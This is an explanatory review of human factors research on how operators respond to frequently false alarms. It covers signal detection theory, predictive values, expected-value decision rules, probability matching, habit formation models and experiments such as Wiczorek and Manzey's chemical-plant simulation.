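# Operator compliance with alarm systems: rational consideration or automatic response

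## What an alarm asks of an operator

An alarm system monitors a machine, a process or a patient and gives a signal, usually a sound or a light, when a measurement leaves its normal range. Chemical plants, cockpits, railways and hospital wards all have them. A person, called the operator, has to notice the signal and respond, but much of the time nothing is wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have long asked how operators decide which alarms to act on, and whether they think much about it.

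Wiczorek and Manzey simulated the job of an operator at the end of a chemical plant's production line in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (2010). A container arrives every eight seconds, and an automatic check shows a green or red light. A red light comes with a diagnosis, such as "molecular weight too high". The operator can click a repair button or let the container go to the customer. Orders for chemicals also keep appearing on another part of the screen, each with a 15-second limit, so every needless repair takes attention from the orders.

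The operator in this simulation cannot check whether a red light is true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, give remote smoke detectors and in-flight icing alerts as real examples of this situation. When other data are available, the operator can act on the alarm, ignore it, or cross-check it against those data before responding. Cross-checking also takes time, and a true alarm sometimes leaves very little.

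### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

An alarm with two states either sounds or stays silent. When something is wrong, sounding is a hit and silence is a miss. When nothing is wrong, sounding is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of dangerous events that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that do. In Wiczorek and Manzey's plant, the hit rate was 0.8 and the false alarm rate was 0.4, so the red light came on for four in five of the bad containers and two in five of the good ones.

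Errors occur because some normal states produce the same sensor readings as dangerous ones. Signal detection theory, a body of mathematics from the 1940s, describes this problem with two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average readings in danger and in normal operation, measured in standard deviations. The threshold is the reading at which the alarm goes off. A better sensor or algorithm raises sensitivity. With a given sensor and algorithm, an engineer can only move the threshold, and moving it to reduce misses increases false alarms.

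*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) describes a cockpit alert that warned student pilots of aircraft on a collision course. In each condition, 80 aircraft went by, 46 of them real conflicts. At a neutral threshold, the alert caught 36 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. At a lower threshold, it caught 42 conflicts and gave 16 false alarms. The lower threshold had six fewer misses but six more false alarms, so the total stayed at 20 errors.

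Which version is better depends on what the errors cost and on how often danger occurs. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula for the best setting:

β* = ((1 − p) / p) × U

Here p is the base rate, meaning how often the dangerous condition occurs, whether or not the alarm sounds, and U is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. β measures how strict the threshold is, and equals the likelihood of a reading at the threshold when there is danger divided by its likelihood in normal operation. Suppose danger is present on one occasion in 100 and a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. Then β* is about 0.1, and the alarm should sound even at readings ten times as likely in normal operation as in danger. If a miss costs only ten times as much, β* is about 10, and the alarm should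 sound only at readings at least ten times or so as likely in danger as in normal operation.

Designers mostly act as if they faced the first case. Wickens and Colcombe report that designers usually set the threshold low because they assume misses are worse than false alarms. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this the "fail-safe approach" and blame it for the many false alarms in almost every safety-related workplace. In medicine, fear of lawsuits also encourages low thresholds, according to *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value*, which reports that 80 to 99 percent of clinical alarms are false.

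Designers who apply the formula, however, usually treat a false alarm as only an interruption, which does a small, fixed amount of harm. If each false alarm also makes the operator slower to answer the next true one, it does more harm than that, and U should be larger than designers assumed.

*Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* distinguishes false alarms, which signal an emergency that does not exist, from nuisance alarms, which annoy operators because they are triggered without regard to context. For example, a value may repeatedly cross its limit, or one fault may set off the alarms of all the connected equipment. An engineer may count such an alarm as correct even though it requires no action from the operator.

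### How likely a given alarm is to be true

Engineers use the hit rate to measure how many of the bad containers an alarm will catch, but an operator looking at a red light wants to know how likely this container is to be bad. That probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true. The equivalent for silence is the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silent periods or "all clear" signals in which nothing is wrong.

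PPV = hits / (hits + false alarms)

NPV = correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses)

Both values depend on the base rate as well as on the alarm. Wiczorek and Manzey used the same alarm throughout and varied only the share of bad containers, from 5 to 80 percent. For 1,000 containers, with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.4, the arithmetic is as follows.

| Bad containers | True alarms | False alarms | PPV | Misses | Correct rejections | NPV |
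|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 40 | 380 | 0.10 | 10 | 570 | 0.98 |
| 200 (20%) | 160 | 320 | 0.33 | 40 | 480 | 0.92 |
| 500 (50%) | 400 | 200 | 0.67 | 100 | 300 | 0.75 |
| 800 (80%) | 640 | 80 | 0.89 | 160 | 120 | 0.43 |

A red light from the same device is wrong nine times in ten in the first row and right nine times in ten in the last. A bad container is twice as likely as a good one to turn the light red (0.8 against 0.4), so a red light doubles the odds that the container is bad, whatever they were before. At a base rate of 5 percent, the odds rise from 1:19 to 2:19, so the container is still probably good. A green light cuts the odds to a third, since 0.2 is a third of 0.6. The two values therefore move in opposite directions as danger becomes rarer, and an operator has less reason to believe an alarm and more reason to believe its silence.

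Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low PPV, because the conditions they guard against are so rare. Du, Huang and Yang (2019) give an example in *Not all information is equal* of an airport scanner that sounds for 95 percent of bags with a threat and stays silent for 95 percent of bags without one. If one bag in 100 holds a threat, then among 10,000 bags the scanner gives 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, a PPV of 16 percent.

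Du and colleagues add that, consequences aside, the security officer need only search 16 bags for every 100 alarms. But the officer doesn't know which 16 alarms are true. The PPV gives only the chance that a particular alarm is true, and whether a 16 percent chance justifies a search depends on the burden of searching and the harm a missed threat would cause.

Operators seldom see any of these figures. Manzey and colleagues assume that operators get a fair idea of the PPV and NPV from experience, because they learn how alarms and quiet periods turn out, but don't learn the underlying hit rate and false alarm rate. This seems right when operators soon find out whether each alarm was correct, but it is less obvious for alarms they ignore and never hear about again.

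### Compliance, reliance and the cry-wolf effect

Operators respond to an alarm system when it is silent as well as when it sounds. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, had students control a simulated production process with the help of a warning light, and suggested that trust in such a system might have two dimensions, compliance and reliance. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, treated the two as forms of response. Compliance is taking the action an alarm indicates when it sounds, and reliance is taking no action, and not checking, while the system is silent. For example, a nurse complies with a monitor by going to the bed whenever it sounds, and relies on it by staying away without looking in while it is quiet.

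The distinction matters because false alarms give an operator reason to comply less, while misses give reason to rely less. Someone working under the conditions in the first row of the table above could sensibly ignore most red lights and trust every green one. Whether people keep compliance and reliance this separate is disputed. Manzey and colleagues cite some experiments in which false alarms weakened only compliance and others in which they also weakened reliance.

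Researchers also measure compliance differently. In Wiczorek and Manzey's plant, any click on the repair button after a red light counted as compliance. Du and colleagues counted only reports of a threat made without first looking at the pictures, which excluded operators who checked and then agreed with the alarm. Rates from the two kinds of study are therefore not comparable. Both definitions cover only behaviour. As *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out, the term "compliance" does not imply a psychological cause. An operator who complies may trust the alarm, fear a reprimand or have stopped noticing that there is a choice.

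In the cry-wolf effect, people respond to alarms more slowly or less often after many false ones. The literature usually traces the term to Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984), whose experiments had little to do with control rooms. Subjects waited for a threatened shock through a series of three warnings. They had three minutes to protect themselves, and Breznitz tracked both their fear and what they did about it. Most of those who took protective action did so as soon as the first warning began. Bliss's doctoral dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), applied the idea to alarms. Breznitz's subjects were waiting for something unpleasant to happen to them, whereas an operator with a suspect alarm is generally busy with another task and stands to lose mainly time.

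The effect does not appear everywhere. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, compared tornado warnings in the southeastern United States with residents' responses. The actual share of false warnings in a county did not predict whether people took shelter, and residents who believed the share was high were, surprisingly, more likely to take shelter. Tornado warnings reach a household far less often than alarms reach an operator, so the finding limits the effect more than it refutes it. Results from driving are also mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warning sounds once the errors included false alarms, whether the system was fairly reliable or rather unreliable. People who tracked the PPV closely would probably treat those two systems differently, unless both PPVs were too low to make a warning worth heeding.

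### Rational and deliberate

The question in the title of Wiczorek and Manzey's paper, whether compliance is "a Product of Rational Consideration", combines two separate questions. One is whether the operator's response is rational, and the other is whether the operator thought about it before responding. An operator can respond rationally without thinking first, or think first and still respond irrationally.

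A response is rational if it has the highest expected value given what the operator can know at the time, however the operator arrived at it. If an alarm is true one time in 500 and acting on it would mean shutting down the plant, an operator who ignores it may have chosen well even on the day it proves true. A response is deliberate if the operator chose it by considering how likely the alarm was to be true or the consequences, even if the choice is bad. A response is automatic if, through repetition, the alarm itself triggers it with little thought about the alarm's content.

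| | Deliberate | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Best available response | A cook hears the smoke alarm, sees that the toast has burnt, and opens a window instead of calling the fire brigade. | An office worker gets up and walks out at the fire bell, as in every drill, without wondering whether there is a fire. |
| Poorer response | A patient learns that a test detects 95 percent of cases of a rare disease, concludes that a positive result means a 95 percent chance of having it, and asks for risky treatment before a second test. | A driver taps away a brake-fluid warning with the same movement that clears every other message on the dashboard. |

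The office worker's habit is a good one because leaving takes a few minutes and staying could be fatal. Somebody weighed this when designing the drill, so the worker doesn't have to. The patient has thought hard but mistaken the hit rate for the positive predictive value (PPV).

Du and colleagues provide some evidence that this last mistake, or one like it, affects how people use alarms. They gave 60 participants a drone-steering task and an automatic threat detector. They told some participants the detector's predictive values and others its hit and correct rejection rates, and had everyone work through an example calculation until they got it right. When the less reliable detector stayed silent, participants who knew the predictive values trusted it without checking in 84 percent of trials, compared with 38 percent for those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates. Its silence was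 correct 92 percent of the time, so the second group lost steering time to needless checks and ended with lower total scores. They may not have reasoned their way to the wrong answer, however. They had not been told the base rate, so they could only guess at the predictive values, and some may have ignored the figures and checked to be safe. Participants also told the experimenters that steering was boring and that they preferred looking at the pictures.

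Such results show which row of the table people belong in, but they are much weaker evidence about the column. Wiczorek and Manzey inferred rational consideration mainly because participants' response rates followed the reliability they perceived. But before the experiment, each participant had practised on 100 containers, with a sound after every wrong response. That practice could have taught participants the odds, or it could equally well have trained a habit.

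## How a calculating operator and a habitual operator would behave

An operator who has learned the odds and one who has learned a habit may act the same way for months. They start to differ when something changes, such as the consequences of a mistake or the reliability of the alarm. To know what differences to look for, it helps to first work out what an operator who weighed every alarm correctly would do.

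### The expected-value rule

An operator who cannot check an alarm can either respond to it or ignore it. Take ignoring it as the baseline. Responding to a true alarm then brings a gain, G, which is the harm prevented minus the cost of the response. Responding to a false alarm brings a loss, F, which is the cost of the response alone. The chance that the alarm is true is its PPV, so responding is better than ignoring when

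PPV × G > (1 − PPV) × F

Adding PPV × F to both sides and dividing by G + F gives

PPV > F / (G + F)

The right-hand side is the response threshold, the PPV above which responding has a higher expected value than ignoring.

Suppose a vibration alarm warns that a pump in a waterworks is about to fail. Switching to the spare pump costs $100 and, if the alarm is true, prevents $2,000 of damage. The gain from responding to a true alarm (G) is then $1,900 and the loss from responding to a false one (F) is $100, so the threshold for responding is 100/2,000, or 5 percent true alarms. If 8 percent of the alarms are true, the expected gain per response is $152 (0.08 × 1,900) and the expected loss is $92 (0.92 × 100). The operator should switch pumps every time, even though 92 percent of the alarms are false.

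Now suppose the alarm sounds on a busy morning, when switching pumps takes ten minutes from other work, at a cost of $150. The operator loses those ten minutes whether or not the alarm is true, so G falls to $1,750 and F rises to $250. The threshold is now 250/2,000, or 12.5 percent. Answering the alarm has an expected gain of $140 and an expected loss of $230, so the operator should ignore it, even though the same alarm was worth answering on a quiet night.

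Weather forecasters use a simpler form of the rule, in which people should act when the chance of bad weather is above C/L, where C is the cost of protection and L is the loss it prevents. (The threshold is the same, since G is then L − C and F is C.) Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who run up the hill for an hour lose $60 of work, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $600 in total, so the threshold is 10 percent. The villagers should have put up with nine false cries for every true one, but they gave up after two or three. Roulston and Smith suggest that they had not weighed the costs and benefits.

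The villagers in the story of the boy who cried wolf had some reason to stop responding, because each false cry was also evidence about how reliable the boy was. Suppose they began with no idea of his reliability and thought every PPV (the probability that a cry meant a real wolf) from 0 to 1 equally likely. After three false cries they would still estimate it at 20 percent, and it would take nine in a row to bring their estimate below 10 percent. But villagers who already thought the boy bored and mischievous could reasonably have stopped much sooner. We therefore can't tell whether people were irrational to stop responding without knowing what they believed beforehand.

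Roulston and Smith call the C/L rule prescriptive, meaning that it says what people should do, and contrast it with descriptive models of what people actually do. The difference affects when forecasters should issue warnings. If everyone complies and protection costs very little compared with the loss, forecasters should warn even when the danger is improbable. Roulston and Smith also consider a public whose compliance rate equals the probability at which forecasters start to warn, so that warning at 10 percent brings 10 percent compliance. If all forecast probabilities are equally common, forecasters should start warning such a public at about 58 percent.

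### All or nothing, unless the operator can check

If the operator cannot tell one pump alarm from another, they all have the same PPV, and the best response to one is the best response to all of them. An operator who answers a share r of the alarms gains, on average,

r × [PPV × G − (1 − PPV) × F]

per alarm. On the quiet night, the part in brackets is $60, so answering half the alarms gains an average of $30 and answering all of them gains $60. On the busy morning it is −$90, and the operator should answer none. Answering only some of the alarms is never better than both of these policies.

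Researchers call this all-or-nothing pattern extreme responding. In the Berlin experiments of Manzey and colleagues, it means responding to at least 90 percent of alarms or ignoring at least 90 percent.

Even so, a calculating operator may answer only some alarms over a shift. With a PPV of 8 percent, the pump operator should answer only at quiet times. An operator who can find out whether an alarm was true only by responding also has a reason to answer one now and then, to check whether the PPV has changed.

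A third option is to check whether the alarm is true before deciding whether to switch pumps. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for doctors who can withhold treatment, test first, or treat without testing. The same method works for the pump. Suppose the operator can look at a second gauge on the busy morning, that this gauge always shows the truth, and that looking takes $30 worth of time. Checking is better than ignoring the alarm if PPV × 1,750 is more than 30, or a PPV above about 2 percent. It is better than switching pumps at once if (1 − PPV) × 250 is more than 30, or a PPV below 88 percent. A check this quick and accurate is therefore the best response to most alarms.

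The check is most valuable when the PPV is at the response threshold, here 12.5 percent, because the operator would otherwise have the most trouble choosing at that point. Manzey and colleagues expected people to cross-check most often at a PPV of 0.5, where an alarm is as likely to be true as false. A calculating operator would do this only if G and F were equal. When a missed danger is much worse than a needless response, cross-checking should peak at a much lower PPV.

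### When operators have evidence of their own

Operators often have some evidence before they check anything, such as the sound of the pump. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes in detail the usual model of this situation, Robinson and Sorkin's from 1985. The model treats the alarm and the operator as two detectors working one after the other. Each has a criterion, the amount of evidence needed before acting. The operator should lower their criterion after an alarm and raise it when the alarm stays silent.

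The more reliable the alarm, the more the criterion should move. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best criterion is

after an alarm: β = (1 − PPV) / PPV

after silence: β = NPV / (1 − NPV)

As in the designer's formula, β means that the evidence must be β times as likely in danger as in normal operation. If the costs differ, both values should be multiplied by F/G.

In Wiczorek and Manzey's chemical plant, 20 percent of the containers are bad. Suppose the operator could also see the colour of the liquid, an imperfect clue to its quality. Without any light, the odds are 4:1 that a container is good, so the operator should repair it only if its colour is at least four times as likely in a bad container as in a good one. After a red light, twice as likely is enough, but after a green light, the colour must be at least 12 times as likely. An operator who followed this rule would repair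 some of the containers with a red light and let others go, depending on their colour.

These figures are right only if the operator and the alarm make their errors independently. For example, if the colour and the red light both depend on the same impurity, the light adds less to what the operator has already seen.

In several experiments, people moved their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) calls this a "sluggish" use of the strategy. Bartlett and McCarley doubt that this shift shows people using the strategy at all, because anyone who tends to agree with the alarm will seem to have a lower criterion after it sounds. They describe simpler strategies that would have the same effect, such as flipping a coin whenever the alarm and the person's own judgement disagree.

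Suppose danger is present half the time, the alarm is right 90 percent of the time, and the operator alone is right 70 percent of the time. Suppose also that each has equal rates of misses and false alarms. The strategies give these results.

| What the operator does | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Flips a coin when the two disagree | 80% |
| Sides with the alarm in 90% of disagreements | 88% |
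| Always follows the alarm | 90% |
| Moves the criterion by the best amount | 90.2% |

An operator who follows such an alarm without thinking loses almost nothing, so a good score is weak evidence that the operator weighed anything. Weighing is worthwhile only for operators whose own judgement is nearly as good as the alarm's.

### Probability matching and trust

In probability matching, people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true, so with a PPV of 0.7 they answer about 70 percent of them. This makes them right 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Answering every alarm would make them right 70 percent of the time, and would be the better policy if missing a true alarm were as bad as answering a false one. People do the same in simple guessing games, where they sometimes bet on the less likely outcome, perhaps because they are looking for a pattern in a random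 series.

Matching can be deliberate. An operator may think "three in ten of these are false, so I'll skip about three in ten", which takes the alarm's reliability into account but still leads to a poor choice because the operator ignores the costs. That operator would answer 70 percent of the alarms whether a missed danger cost $10 or $10 million.

Manzey and colleagues point out that matching looks the same as extreme responding when the PPV is 0.1 or 0.9, since a person who matches then ignores or answers 90 percent of the alarms. To tell the two apart, an experiment has to include PPVs between these values, and researchers have to look at each person separately. If everyone in a group follows the expected-value rule perfectly but weighs the consequences differently, their thresholds might range evenly from 0 to 1. At a PPV of 0.3, 30 percent of that group would answer every alarm and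 the rest would answer none, so the average response rate would be 30 percent, exactly as if everyone were matching.

Another common explanation is that false alarms reduce an operator's trust in the system, and operators who trust it less comply less. When operators can also judge for themselves, they follow the alarm if they trust it more than their own judgement. To study this, Wiczorek and Meyer gave participants one of two alarm systems, with a PPV and NPV of either 0.9 or 0.7, and also had them do the task without help.

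If trust is the operator's running estimate of the PPV, it fits into the expected-value rule and the two accounts agree. They differ if trust is a more general feeling about the system. Operators annoyed by false alarms might then start checking while the system is silent, even if it has never missed anything. They might also keep trusting an alarm whose reliability had fallen, or stop trusting a good one after a single absurd mistake. Trust alone does not explain how operators take costs into account. For example, they may not answer a trusted alarm when responding would take half an hour.

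### Habit

Habit makes a repeated response automatic. According to Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), habit memory brings a specific response to mind quickly and is slow to change. They also found that although habits do not depend on goals, people can act on both at once. An operator's habitual response may therefore be the one the operator would have chosen anyway.

Many computer models treat habits as the result of rewards, but Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in *Habits without Values*, built one in which people become more likely to repeat an action simply because they have taken it. The basic calculation, which *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* sets out for a choice between two actions, is

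new H = H + α × (a − H)

H is the strength of the habit, from 0 to 1. The value of a is 1 if the person takes the action this time and 0 otherwise. α is the learning rate, the fraction of the remaining distance that H moves each time. The result of the action does not appear in the equation.

If an operator has never seen an alarm before and dismisses it every time, with a learning rate (α) of 0.05, the strength of the habit is 0.05 after the first dismissal and 0.0975 after the second. After n dismissals it is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, so after 60 it is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.95. The learning rate makes a large difference. The table compares the three rates that *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (2022) used when it applied the equation to physicians.

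| Dismissals in a row | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 60 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Suppose alarm number 61 is true. If the operator dismisses it and the pump breaks, the habit of dismissing alarms still gets slightly stronger, because the equation depends only on what the operator did. If the operator answers the alarm, the habit's strength falls from 0.95 to 0.91. It would take 13 answered alarms in a row to bring it below one half. The broken pump may shock an operator into behaving differently the next day, but in this model that change has to come from thinking about the consequences, and the habit works against it.

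The model also includes a "goal-directed" system, which chooses actions by their expected results. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues explain that this system's choices are "passed on" to the habit system, which learns from every action, whatever the reason for it. An operator who sensibly decides to ignore a bad alarm will, after enough repetitions, ignore it from habit. In their simulation, one action was rewarded half the time and another never was, and after 1,000 trials the rewards were swapped. The goal-directed system soon favoured the second action, but the habit system kept favouring the first long after the switch.

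*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) explains why a habitual response should also be fast. In its model, a person's preference for each action builds up over time, and the person acts when one preference reaches a certain level. A strong habit makes the preference for an action start closer to that level, and the person's goals determine how fast each preference grows from there. If an operator's preference for dismissing an alarm starts close enough, the operator may dismiss it before the content of the message can affect the decision.

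It is uncertain whether repetition alone is enough to form a habit. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, wrote that the model of Miller and colleagues lacked direct experimental evidence. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) have since provided some in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*. They trained people over several days on tasks that separated how often participants chose something from how much reward it brought, and found that frequent choices produced stronger habits, even without any reward. But people who seemed habitual on one laboratory test were not especially habitual on others, or in their own accounts of daily life, so a single test of habit is a poor way to classify operators.

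People can also restrain a habit to some extent. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, participants had only 600 milliseconds to respond. A habit that strengthened with repetition explained their behaviour better than one of constant strength. But at least half of them adjusted how much the habit influenced them according to whether it suited the task.

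### Tests that separate the accounts

The table gives the behaviour that each account predicts in its pure form. Real operators may well combine them.

| Test | Expected value | Matching | Trust | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missed danger becomes more costly | Answers all alarms once the threshold falls below the PPV | No change | No clear change | No change |
| The alarm becomes more reliable | Answers all alarms once the PPV rises above the threshold | Answers more, in step with the PPV | Answers more as trust recovers | Carries on as before |
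| The operator learns a new PPV from a manual | Uses it at once | Matches it at once | Depends on whether the operator believes it | No change |
| Response time | Slower for alarms near the threshold | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Faster with repetition |
| The content of the alarm | Read if it could change the decision | Not needed | Not needed | Mostly unread |

In the standard test for habits, as Watson and colleagues describe it, experimenters train people or animals to do something for a reward, then make the reward worthless or stop the action from producing it. If the action continues, they call it a habit. An experimenter could test responses to alarms in a similar way, by raising the penalty for a missed danger or replacing a bad sensor with a good one, and seeing whether people who have been ignoring the alarm begin to answer it.

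Operators who adjust their responses when an alarm's reliability changes are not acting from habit alone. Operators may fail to adjust for several reasons. A calculating operator whose threshold for responding is 12.5 percent should answer every alarm whether the PPV is 0.2 or 0.8, so a large change in reliability may rightly have no effect. Operators who never investigate an alarm may also not find out that it has improved. Watson and colleagues warn that people who fail to adjust may be confused or trying things out, and that averages can hide habits. In one experiment they discuss, about two-thirds of participants kept working just as hard for a reward that had lost its value, but the group average still suggested goal-directed behaviour.

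Giving people a new figure for the PPV is a clearer test, because they have not yet formed a habit around it. If their responses change within the first few alarms, they must have used the figure, although they may have used it to match their response rate to the PPV. If their responses stay the same, they may not have believed the figure.

Without such a figure, researchers can look at how quickly people adjust, but this is harder to interpret. Meyer and Ballas (1997), in *Two-detector signal detection analysis of learning to use alarms*, had participants judge whether a simulated system was faulty, in five blocks of 100 trials. Participants with different warning systems already responded differently in the first block, but then moved towards the best response only slowly, and in some conditions not at all. In 100 trials, a person can get a rough idea of the odds, but can also build a habit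 of almost full strength if the learning rate is 0.05.

An operator's response speed is better evidence of whether they deliberated than of whether they acted rationally. Nebe and colleagues cite findings that people cannot overrule a habit when they respond within about 600 milliseconds, so a very fast response to an alarm probably involved little thought at that moment. But the operator may have decided earlier, for instance at the start of a shift, to ignore a certain alarm until an engineer repaired the sensor. Each dismissal would then be quick and automatic, even though the operator had thought the decision through.

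Giving people more work can also bring out habits. In *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues had people respond to signals whose rewards had lost their value, and found that those with something else to remember were more likely to keep responding. With alarms, this test works only if the habit is to answer them. If busy operators ignore more alarms, they may be falling back on a habit of ignoring them, or they may have worked out that their time is now worth more. But if operators have been trained to answer every alarm, extra work should make habitual operators answer more of the alarms they ought to ignore, and calculating operators answer fewer.

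The last test is whether operators read the alarm. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* treats dismissals within one second as probably automatic, because a physician could hardly have read the text in that time. But a calculating operator also has no reason to read a message that is always the same. A stronger test is to put something new and important into a familiar alarm, such as the name of a different pump, and see whether the operator responds differently.

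All the accounts predict much the same behaviour when an alarm is almost always false, little depends on it and nothing has changed for a long time. The calculating operator ignores it because the PPV is below the threshold, and the distrustful operator ignores it because it has been wrong so often. The habitual operator ignores it because they ignored it the last hundred times, and an operator who matches their response rate to the proportion of true alarms answers only occasionally. The accounts also all predict that operators will answer an alarm that is nearly always true and easy to answer, provided that they have answered it from the start.

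This overlap can make people look more rational than they are. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, participants had an aid that was right 60, 85 or 96 percent of the time, and they tended to underuse it. With the 60 percent aid this hardly mattered, and their results were close to the best possible, but with the better aids they fell well short. An experimenter who tested only the 60 percent aid could have concluded that people weigh advice almost perfectly.

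## Experiments with alarms that cannot be checked

In 1995, two research groups published experiments on how people respond to alarms that are often false, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. One group found that people responded in close to the way that would earn them the most. The other found that about nine in ten people used probability matching, which usually earns less than the best policy.

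### Two results from 1995

Getty and colleagues measured how quickly people responded to warnings that occasionally interrupted a tracking task. Bonuses and penalties depended on both tracking accuracy and response speed, so participants lost out if they either dropped the tracking for every warning or delayed their responses.

When most warnings were true, participants responded fast. At middle-to-low PPVs, their response times fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow, and at low PPVs most responses were slow. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of the experiment, most responses were still fast when 39 percent of the warnings were true, but most were slow at 25 percent. Getty and colleagues called the participants' strategies "essentially optimal" for the payoffs.

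The two clusters suggest that participants either turned to the warning at once or left it until later, much as the expected-value rule prescribes. If false alarms had simply worn down their willingness to respond, response times should have lengthened gradually as the PPV fell. But the bonuses and penalties could also have trained participants to respond in these two ways without working anything out, and Getty and colleagues described the experiment as preliminary.

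In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) counted how many alarms 138 undergraduates answered while doing a demanding task that required both thought and manual control. Of the alarms, 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. They also differed in urgency, with a green, yellow or red signal paired with a more or less urgent sound from an airliner's cockpit. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The other 10 percent, or about 14 people, answered either all of the alarms or none of them.

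The differences in urgency make this result harder to interpret. If the three colours were equally common, someone who answered every red alarm and no others would have answered a third of all alarms, and someone who skipped only the green ones would have answered two-thirds. Both rules would be sensible if red alarms mattered more, but either could look like matching. Few students can have followed such a rule strictly, though, because Bliss, whose dissertation appears to describe the same 138 students, found that urgency changed response rates only modestly.

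### A price on every decision

In Wiczorek and Manzey's chemical plant experiment, participants gained 2 points for each correct decision about a container and lost 2 for each wrong one, whether they repaired a good container or let a bad one through. They also gained 1.5 points for each correct order of chemicals. They received €7 for taking part and up to €8 more depending on their points, and took home €13.10 on average.

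The 56 participants worked in five groups of 10 to 12 people, with PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At a PPV of 0.3, ignoring a red light is right 70 percent of the time and gains an average of 0.8 points (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2), while answering it loses an average of 0.8 points. A person who matches their response rate to the PPV answers 30 percent of the red lights and ignores 70 percent, gaining an average of 0.32 points (0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.8). The same calculation gives these averages for all five groups.

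| PPV | Points per alarm if ignoring all | If matching | If answering all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.28 | −1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.32 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | −1.6 | 1.28 | 1.6 |

The response threshold is therefore 0.5, or slightly higher if the time spent on a repair is counted. Participants with PPVs of 0.5 or less sent about 75 correct orders in a 13-minute block, which earned them about 1.5 points every ten seconds. If a repair took two seconds, they would lose about 0.3 points in orders, which would raise the threshold to about 0.54. The best policy was therefore to ignore every red light at PPVs of 0.1 and 0.3 and respond to every one at 0.7 and 0.9, while at 0.5 the choice made almost no difference.

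The average responses came fairly close to this. In the second of two blocks, participants answered about 16 percent of the red lights at a PPV of 0.1 and more than 90 percent at 0.7 and 0.9, with a sharp rise between 0.5 and 0.7. After the practice block, each person had estimated how many of the alarms were true. These estimates were nearly right, though too low for very reliable alarms and too high for very unreliable ones. The correlation between a person's estimate and their later response rate was 0.65. Wiczorek and Manzey concluded that participants had probably tried to maximise their expected value.

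The correlation supports this conclusion less than it seems to. Suppose five groups of equal size all knew their PPV exactly. If everyone followed the best policy, and the people at 0.5 split evenly between answering all alarms and answering none, the correlation would be about 0.85. If everyone matched their response rate to the PPV, it would be 1. A high correlation therefore shows that people's responses depended on the alarm's reliability, but not whether they used that reliability well.

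It is also unclear how much the participants' own estimates mattered. Manzey and colleagues report that the experimenters showed participants a table with the true numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections as soon as they had given their estimates, so everyone began the main task with a better figure than their own. The estimates may have predicted responses mainly because both depended on the group a person was in.

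### What the averages concealed

The first experiment in Manzey and colleagues' paper appears to use the same people as Wiczorek and Manzey's paper, published four years earlier. Both papers describe 27 women and 29 men with a mean age of 26.98 years, the same five PPVs and the same payments, so they should count as one piece of evidence. Only the later paper includes a separate analysis of each person.

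Of the 56 participants, 35 were extreme responders, who either ignored or answered at least 90 percent of the red lights in the second block. Manzey and colleagues had expected most people to show probability matching at PPVs from 0.3 to 0.7. Wiczorek and Manzey had also described the average response rates at low PPVs as "a kind of probability matching". Manzey and colleagues report some of the numbers below only as totals, but the rest can be worked out from their test statistics.

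| PPV | People | Ignored nearly all | Answered nearly all | Mixed | Average response rate of mixed responders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 66% |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | – |

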